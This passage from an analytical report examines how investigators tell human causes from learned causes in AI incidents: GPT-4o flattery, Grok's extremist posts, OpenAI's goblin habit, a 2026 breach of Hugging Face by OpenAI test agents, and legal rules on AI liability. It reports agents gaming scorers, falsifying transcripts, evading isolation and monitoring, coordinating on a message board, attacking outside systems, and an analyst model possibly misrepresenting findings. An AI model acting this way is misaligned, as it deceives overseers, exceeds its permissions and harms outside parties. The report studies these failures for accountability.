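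Its account of the human decisions is firmer. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published model guidelines discouraged flattery, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The update did well on the existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Nobody asked for a model that flatters, so the behaviour was learned, but the testers' warning makes it harder to say that a careful team would also have released the update.

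Outsiders could see the flattery but could not inspect the rewards, their weights or the testers' comments. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He was praising its detail, but had no way to verify it.

### Grok's two incidents

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network, X. In May 2025, it started making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to questions on various topics. It appeared normal again the next day. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company said an employee had got around its code review to modify the chatbot. If so, this was deliberate design, though by one person rather than the company.

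Grok generated the explanation that its system prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" story as real. The false confessions in *AuditBench* showed that such an explanation is weak evidence without the prompt itself. xAI did not disclose who the employee was or how they had changed Grok, so outsiders could not examine the motive.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added a public instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) reported this change in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* and thought that Grok's training and the material it collects had probably played a role too. Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which would put part of the blame on the users.

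xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that the trouble began with an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, in code that fed into Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and it removed the old code. It blamed the prompt and not the language model.

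A sudden change at a known hour suggests a cause outside the weights, unless xAI also replaced the model that week. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. An instruction to match the tone of a post leads to praise of Hitler only if the model doesn't refuse, and a model learns in training what to refuse. The outdated instruction and the model's compliance may each have been necessary, like the biased approvals and the learned weight in the bank's program. Giving the same instruction and the same posts to other companies' models could test this.

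A few days later, xAI described two more problems, both with its new model, Grok 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that when users asked Grok for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. It also said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Nobody seems to have specified either behaviour. The first was partly a consequence of the earlier incident, because the new model could find Grok's earlier posts online.

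xAI dealt with these problems by changing the prompts, and it published the changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can read the published prompts, but they cannot confirm that Grok was running on them at a given moment. The questions in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the office of Senator Hickenlooper, indicate what else was missing. The letter asks what checks xAI had introduced after the May incident, whether it had followed its usual review process in both months, and whether its tests before the updates had given any warning. It also raises the possibility of a version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be a feature rather than a bug.

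### OpenAI's goblins

The fourth case did no harm, but it has the most detailed published diagnosis. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company was not alarmed at first. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* mentions users who complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation".

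OpenAI then noticed that many of the mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. These responses made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions. The other 97.5 per cent of responses contained the remaining third, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The figures indicate where to look, but they do not establish that training was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could produce some mentions of goblins without any special training, and people who choose that personality may talk more about fantasy games. The prompt could not explain the third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy setting.

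The researchers then examined the rewards. Codex, OpenAI's AI programming agent, helped them compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Because the task was the same, differences in topic could not explain the result. The reward for a Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to favour the answers with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

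If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, outputs with goblins should have scored higher in about half of the datasets and lower in the rest. OpenAI did not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2 per cent is 21, with goblin outputs scoring higher in 16. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, as long as the datasets were reasonably independent of one another.

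OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in other answers. It tracked mentions during training and found that they had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 in a sample of Nerdy answers, they might have doubled from 2 to 4 in a sample of ordinary ones. This fits the idea that the model carried the habit over from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones, though another change in training could also have raised both.

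Later fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, and a model that imitates answers full of goblins will write more of them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons appeared too often, but that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

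When OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, mentions of goblins fell. This confirms that the personality produced many of them, but the drop would have happened whether the prompt or the reward was to blame. GPT-5.5 gives better evidence about training. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, which ran on GPT-5.5, to suppress the mentions.

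The test for separating reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation gives different results at different stages of this history. Under the Nerdy prompt, writing about goblins earned a high score, so the objective was at fault. That reward did not apply in ordinary conversations, so there the model had generalised the habit without anyone wanting it to. Once goblins were in the fine-tuning examples, a model that wrote about them was imitating its data correctly, and the fault was in the data.

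OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for later training. It did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. It also did not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins. It acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case something earlier could be part of the cause.

Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in their own conversations with the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes Codex's instruction against mentioning them, so anyone could compare the model's behaviour with and without that instruction. These checks can confirm the habit, but the evidence for its cause (the rewards, training data and usage figures) stayed inside the company.

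### Companies that investigate themselves

In these investigations, people with access to records named specific causes, and some of their evidence was strong. This suggests that people can sometimes tell human causes from learned ones. OpenAI had help from an AI agent in the goblin case, but the crash investigators relied on logs, video, simulations and road tests. As far as the published accounts show, no investigator had to interpret a model's weights.

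In three of the four cases, however, the investigator was also the company responsible. Its engineers had the records and knew where to look, but the company decided what to publish and when to stop looking. xAI blamed an employee who broke the rules and then a piece of old code, and neither explanation reflects badly on the model it sells. Both may be true, but the public has little evidence beyond xAI's own statements. OpenAI's admission that it released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts is easier to believe, because the company had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it. Its openness about goblins is less informative, since that story did it little harm, and a company might be much less open about a fault that had killed someone.

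The Tempe investigation shows what an independent body can add. The NTSB examined why Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It also found that supervisors had rarely watched the video of operators, and that the head of operations, who was in charge of safety, had no experience in safety management. A company that investigated only its software could have stopped at the lost tracking history. A company can also learn about its own management by commissioning an outside review, as Uber did. That review recommended unannounced checks on operators.

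Four successes also do not show how often investigators succeed, because a company that fails to find a cause may publish nothing. If engineers solved only one case in ten and wrote post-mortems only about those, every published post-mortem would still name a cause.

These cases were also probably easier to investigate than most. The crash happened at a known second, in a car full of recording equipment. The flattery and Grok's July posts followed updates with known dates, and the goblins could be found with a word search. Even so, OpenAI found the link between the goblins and the Nerdy personality about four months after it first looked at them. An auditor examining a loan program that has discriminated since its first day would have no earlier, fairer version to compare it with and no single word to search for in its decisions.

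## The 2026 breaches by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and let outside investigators examine part of the evidence. We can therefore compare two accounts of the causes, whereas for GPT-4o's flattery, Grok and the goblins we had only the account of the company involved.

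### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. As KQED summarised it, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service, and about 1,200 used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They mostly discussed how to pass their tasks without solving them.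 One agent directed much of this work, sending hundreds of assignments to others.

On 11 July, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Early the next day, many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

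Hugging Face also investigated, and its reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The evidence for the attack itself therefore does not depend on OpenAI, though the evidence for its causes mostly does.

### Human causes

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents with unsolved tasks presumably worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the board.

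Isolation was weak because the agents shared a service through which they could notice one another. Some of them also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had not known about all the flaws that made this possible, so the flaws alone do not show that the company was careless.

The missed warnings are better evidence of human error. In May, agents in training used the service to exchange notes and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI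 says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time, and admits that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

OpenAI had also removed the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, restoring those products' standard instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack computers outside their task, in some cases more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In July, it monitored reasoning mainly when its own employees used coding agents. These estimates are preliminary and come from the company itself, but they suggest that a different configuration could have prevented the attack.

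OpenAI searched its old training runs and found that training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent had copied an answer from a place it was not supposed to reach, and another had given itself extra powers to complete a task its tools did not allow. The stated objective was at fault in both cases, as it was in CoastRunners.

### Learned causes

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, so its persistence was partly deliberate, but nobody specified that a persistent agent would turn to forbidden methods when given an impossible task. The same thing had happened outside cybersecurity in May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed and tried to get around its restrictions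 to fetch them.

Reward hacking and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common during the training runs that led to the research model. This would be expected if the model was learning to cheat from its rewards. But the model was also becoming more capable, so some of the increase could be because it was getting better at finding loopholes.

The coordination has a less direct origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from it to improvised channels. During one training run, the frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. The research model had also been in training while the earlier message board existed. If it learned to use such boards during that training, the warnings that OpenAI missed in May were a chance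 to prevent this as well as to repair the service.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to wider misconduct. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on a report in *Fortune*, mentions a closer parallel. In a cybersecurity exercise, a model that Anthropic had rewarded for exploiting loopholes attacked systems outside its task to get the right answers. This does not show how much such training contributed to the events in July.

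The same article reports an analysis of the test's scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one caught cheating. If success is worth 1 point, failure is worth 0 and the chance of cheating undetected is p, cheating is worth p points on average and honesty is worth nothing. Suppose instead that an agent caught cheating lost c points. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if

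p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 4 points, the chance of success would have to exceed 80 per cent. Knox thinks the lack of a penalty was probably one reason the agents acted as they did. But a test score does not change a model's weights, so a penalty could have deterred only agents that had information about it and had already learned to pursue high scores.

The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. They did not submit the data because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed at once. The attack earned them nothing under the actual objective, although training had rewarded similar behaviour. The case therefore resembles the goblins, which also appeared where the reward did not apply.

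The table compares how the two reports treat each cause.

| Cause | Human or learned | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Human, unintended | A significant factor | Drove agents to look for ways to cheat |
| Weak isolation | Human, unintended | Existing controls needed strengthening | Describe the shared service, but did not assess the safeguards |
| Missed warnings | Human | Admits it could have responded sooner | Did not assess the response |
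| Safeguards switched off | Human, deliberate | Restoring them greatly reduces the behaviour | Think one of them would probably have blocked many of the actions |
| Rewards for cheating in training | Human, unintended | Found examples in past training runs | Did not examine training |
| Persistence | Trained deliberately, with unintended results | Amplified the misconduct | Note that some agents could run for days |
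| Reward hacking | Learned | Increased during training | Describe it in detail, but not its origin |
| Coordination | Learned, after training with an official tool | Generalised from that tool | Mention that training as a possible explanation |

### Where the two reports disagree

The reports disagree about the agents' aim. OpenAI writes that they went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face's investigators also believed the agents were looking for reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

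An agent with either goal might have downloaded the same datasets, so Hugging Face's logs cannot show which goal the agents had. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this difficulty in general terms. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence, and Wijk and colleagues quote it at length. Each explanation may also be true of some agents or on some days.

How to prevent further breaches depends on the agents' goal. If it was to get the solutions, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by keeping the solutions out of reach. If it was to deceive a scorer, the agents might behave similarly in any test they thought had one.

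OpenAI calls the models' actions "a byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluations. That description leaves out Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. They thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Many had also received assignments from other agents and may have taken these for instructions.

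The reports also appear to contradict each other about whether the records were altered. OpenAI observed agents trying to manipulate the record of their tool use, but says none of these attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, but its report does not clarify this. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool automated scorers rather than people.

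Where the two reports agree, each provides only limited support for the other. Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's data and interviewed nine of its researchers, and OpenAI used their findings in its own analysis. However, Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their work did not include checking its claims.

### Records that the agents could alter

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated from this that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board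 between 7 and 13 July.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, which showed one command when the computer had run another. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50 per cent.

An agent that can alter the log creates a new obstacle to attribution. An investigator may blame a harmless command or mistake a deliberate act for a malfunction. The AI judges in Who&When did not have this problem, because their logs recorded each step as it happened.

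All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. For example, one command should have printed "REAL" but apparently printed "SPOOFTEST". The researchers looked for subtler cases and found none. Successful tampering might leave no trace, but they argue that agents capable of it would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. This argument is reasonable, but a comparison with records that the agents could not reach would be stronger evidence. Hugging Face's logs may be useful for such a comparison, at least for the attack itself.

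The agents did not alter their written reasoning, even when it described plans to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so the models had learned to write it without regard for whether scorers would read it. If so, a human decision about training preserved some of the best evidence about the agents' motives.

Later evidence might be harder to preserve. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the breach, including any notes its agent had left for "future versions of itself".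 OpenAI has encrypted the research model and withdrawn it from use. This preserves the weights for a future investigator, but Wijk and colleagues could not question the model or test it under other conditions.

### An analyst from the same family

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65,000 hours. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free computing credits that the researchers valued at about $400,000.

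GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and 122 of the transcripts in the larger set came from its agents. The Etzionis proposed separate systems for operation and oversight, but here the same model filled both roles. Wijk and colleagues write that they could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately given a misleading picture. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

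The investigators found that one analysis agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it.

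This kind of error can distort attribution even if the analyst is honest. Describing sabotage as approved teamwork makes a learned willingness to deceive look like obedience to instructions. Wijk and colleagues checked some of the work by hand, but the material was so hard to interpret that they often had to accept the analysts' conclusions. They think a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read everything in the time available.

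ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that, according to Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, safety restrictions prevented closed models from analysing the attack. The company switched to an open model that it could adapt and run on its own computers. OpenAI's restrictions also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI lifted them. An investigator who relies on the suspect company's model may therefore need that company's permission to ask the necessary questions.

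### How independent the inquiry was

The main argument against calling the inquiry fully independent is that OpenAI set many of its terms. The company chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems later in July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Several other topics were excluded, including how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than a hundred.

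Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they asked. They admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

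The restrictions affect the account of why the agents acted more than the account of what they did. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning for the main days of the attack, but only OpenAI supplied the evidence that training had rewarded cheating and that cheating had increased as a result. The NTSB also relied on Uber's data, but it chose its own questions and could examine the company's management.

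California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a stronger complaint about access when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public, and the total does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

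### What "misconfiguration" leaves out

Misconfiguration, meaning that somebody set up the environment wrongly, is often a correct but incomplete explanation for an agent's escape from a test. It can explain why the agent had an impossible task, or why it had a way out. OpenAI uses the word in its report for some of the faults that make training tasks unsolvable, and warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise secure system.

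The existence of a way out does not explain why the agent used it. Tens of thousands of agents ran in OpenAI's test, and about 1,200 of them, at most about 6 per cent, used the message board. Many of the others may have had solvable tasks or less time, so the figure does not measure how well they would have behaved. But it shows that the shared environment did not determine what each agent did.

The word "misconfiguration" can also make a decision sound like an accident. OpenAI switched off its safeguards on purpose, gave some agents enough computing power to run for days, and resumed testing after the events of early July. Nissenbaum's complaint about "bugs" also applies to "misconfiguration", because it sounds like a technical fault that nobody in particular has to answer for.

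Critics of OpenAI blame people much more directly. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit, as Boone reports, describes models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitors. Bonta's argument therefore also depends on the models' conduct, because the attack was predictable only if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its models had learned to act like this.

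The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Financiarul mentions more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading AI companies left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including websites of US government agencies. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. If similar conduct appears in environments that different companies built, one company's faulty settings cannot explain all of it. Similar training methods are a plausible common cause, but so are similar mistakes in setting up tests.

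OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. This may be a fair objection to singling out OpenAI, but it fits poorly with the company's description of the July attack as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

To separate the environment's contribution from the model's, OpenAI could run the same model in a repaired environment with solvable tasks, and run a model with different training in a secure copy of the faulty environment. If the misconduct stopped in the first test and recurred in the second, the environment would be the main explanation. The opposite result would suggest that training was. OpenAI's test of its standard instructions provides part of this evidence by showing that the instructions make a large difference, but its report does not describe the full comparison.

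On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent running on another internal model allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The escape suggests that the first round of repairs had not removed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The delay was a human failure, because nobody had set the alarm to stop the run.

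## What the law needs to know about the cause

A court rarely has to settle everything about the cause of a harm, only what the relevant legal rule requires. To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show what somebody intended, while a person injured by a defective machine may not have to prove anything about its makers' conduct. The applicants the imagined bank refused could therefore win under one rule and lose under another on the same facts.

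### Rules that depend on intent

Criminal law, fraud law and bans on deliberate discrimination all concern somebody's state of mind. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that opaque AI defeats such rules. He divides legal tests of intent into three kinds:

- Effect intent: whether a person meant to bring about a forbidden result. A trading program told only to maximise profit might manipulate a market without its owner ever expecting it to.
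- Basis intent: whether a person had a legitimate reason for acting. A dominant software maker lets an AI system remove slow features from its product, and it removes one that a competitor depends on. It may have done so to improve speed or because harming the competitor was profitable.
- Gatekeeping intent: whether a claim can go ahead at all. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a neutral law that burdens one race more than another is constitutional unless there is evidence of discriminatory intent. A judge who follows a sentencing program trained on biased past sentences has no such intent, and neither does the program.

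The sentencing example shows a real gap in the law, but opacity does not cause it. Even if the judge could read every step of the program's calculation, he would still have meant no harm, and the defendants would still have no constitutional claim.

Opacity matters more in the software example. Bathaee supposes there is evidence that the company wanted to hurt its competitor, which leaves open whether this wish led to the removal. He thinks nobody could find out by examining the program afterwards. An expert might now test this by running the program again without any data on the competitor, if the company had kept the program and its inputs.

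Bathaee would reply that this works only for what he calls a weak black box, where an expert can use the outputs to roughly rank the inputs by importance. Even a rough ranking is impossible for a strong black box. He presents both as idealisations, and the bank's program is at most a weak black box, because paired tests show whether race or postcode changes its decisions.

A hand-written rule also doesn't prove intent. The programmer who wrote model C's postcode penalty may have believed that people in those neighbourhoods defaulted more often, while model B's learned penalty is deliberate if a manager chose the training data to produce it. Evidence of intent would be the kind Bathaee says courts have always used, such as e-mails, letters and memos.

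American courts also treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A bank manager who thinks the program probably discriminates, and cancels the test that would confirm it, could meet both conditions. Bathaee adds that blind reliance on a system its user can't understand may itself be evidence of unlawful intent, so opacity doesn't always protect a defendant.

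### Foreseeable harm

Negligence doesn't require intent, but a defendant is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that if even a program's creator cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either.

This takes foreseeability too narrowly. According to the tort law textbook that Bathaee cites, the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, which is easier than predicting how it would come about. A bank that trains a program on prejudiced decisions can expect discrimination without knowing which weight will produce it. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* (2021) describes work by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, who identified four specific and foreseeable points at which autonomous systems fail. One is when developers do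 not tell buyers how a system may misidentify real objects.

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) thinks the main difficulty is that many human decisions contribute to a single harm. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly finds that people control every step of making an AI product, yet victims have very few legal remedies when the product is unsafe. If they are right, courts mostly need better ways to sort out what each person contributed, and a theory of machine conduct would not help much.

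Bathaee's point about timing is harder to answer. In an American federal court, a claimant has to allege a plausible link between the defendant's conduct and her injury before she can demand the defendant's documents. An expert can usually audit the AI system only after that, so she may lose because the defendant has the evidence she needs.

### Rules about effects

Etzioni and Etzioni cite the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power* to argue that it is important to establish whether a harm was deliberate, but the case is better known for holding that an employer can violate the ban on employment discrimination without intending to discriminate. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The Court ruled against the company because these requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants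 and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work.

This is called a disparate impact claim, and it usually has three steps. First, the claimants show that a practice disproportionately affects one group. The defendant then has to justify the practice, for example by showing that a penalty predicts missed repayments. If the defendant succeeds, the claimants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

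The bank's numbers show how little the origin of the penalty matters here. Suppose that without the penalty, the program would approve 60 per cent of black and white applicants alike. The penalty in models B and C applies to 2,750 black applicants and 250 white ones, and it changes the decision for one in ten of them. The program then approves 1,525 of 3,000 black applicants, or 50.8 per cent, and 4,175 of 7,000 white applicants, or 59.6 per cent. The black approval rate is

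50.8 / 59.6 ≈ 0.85

of the white one. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employment cases in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the bank would pass it. But with 10,000 applicants, a gap of almost nine percentage points is far too large to be chance, so the claimants could still make their case. Every figure is the same whether a programmer wrote the penalty or the program learned it.

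In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which makes hiring software, claiming that its screening tools had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent, to go ahead.

However, bank customers in the United States cannot count on this route. *Griggs* concerned employment, and it is disputed whether the lending laws support similar claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

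Product liability also doesn't depend on the maker's state of mind. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The table applies each rule to the bank.

| Rule | What the applicants must prove | Whether it matters that the program learned the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate discrimination | Somebody at the bank meant to disadvantage black applicants | Only as a clue to what people intended |
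| Constitutional equality, if a public agency made the loans | The agency had a discriminatory purpose | Only as a clue to what people intended |
| Negligence, where the law allows it for a refused loan | The bank was careless and the harm was foreseeable | Sometimes, because a learned penalty can be harder to foresee |
| Disparate impact, where it covers lending | The program refuses black applicants disproportionately often | No |
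| EU product liability | Not available for a refused loan | No |

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Defendants have occasionally argued that an AI system, rather than the company using it, was responsible, but this defence does not seem to have succeeded in any prominent case. The clearest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case from 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg treated Grok's false claims about Campact, a German campaign group, as xAI's own and ordered the company to stop spreading them.

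California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, usually called AB 316, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, and the section took effect on 1 January 2026.

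The enacted version is more favourable to defendants than the original. As Krell introduced it, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained the ban but did not list the defences that would remain available. Under the final text, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that other people or organisations share the fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

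Under this section, the bank couldn't escape liability by arguing that its program discriminated on its own. It could still argue that a data supplier was partly to blame, or that no careful bank would have expected the program to learn the penalty. Almost the same evidence may support this last argument and the forbidden one. A judge would have to admit it as proof of what the bank should have expected, but not as proof that the program was to blame.

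The ban also doesn't help a claimant who cannot prove her case, because it removes an excuse without creating a new duty. Its effect on California's suit against OpenAI is uncertain because the section covers harm "to the plaintiff", and the July attack harmed Hugging Face, not the state's attorney general, who is the plaintiff.

### Europe's presumptions

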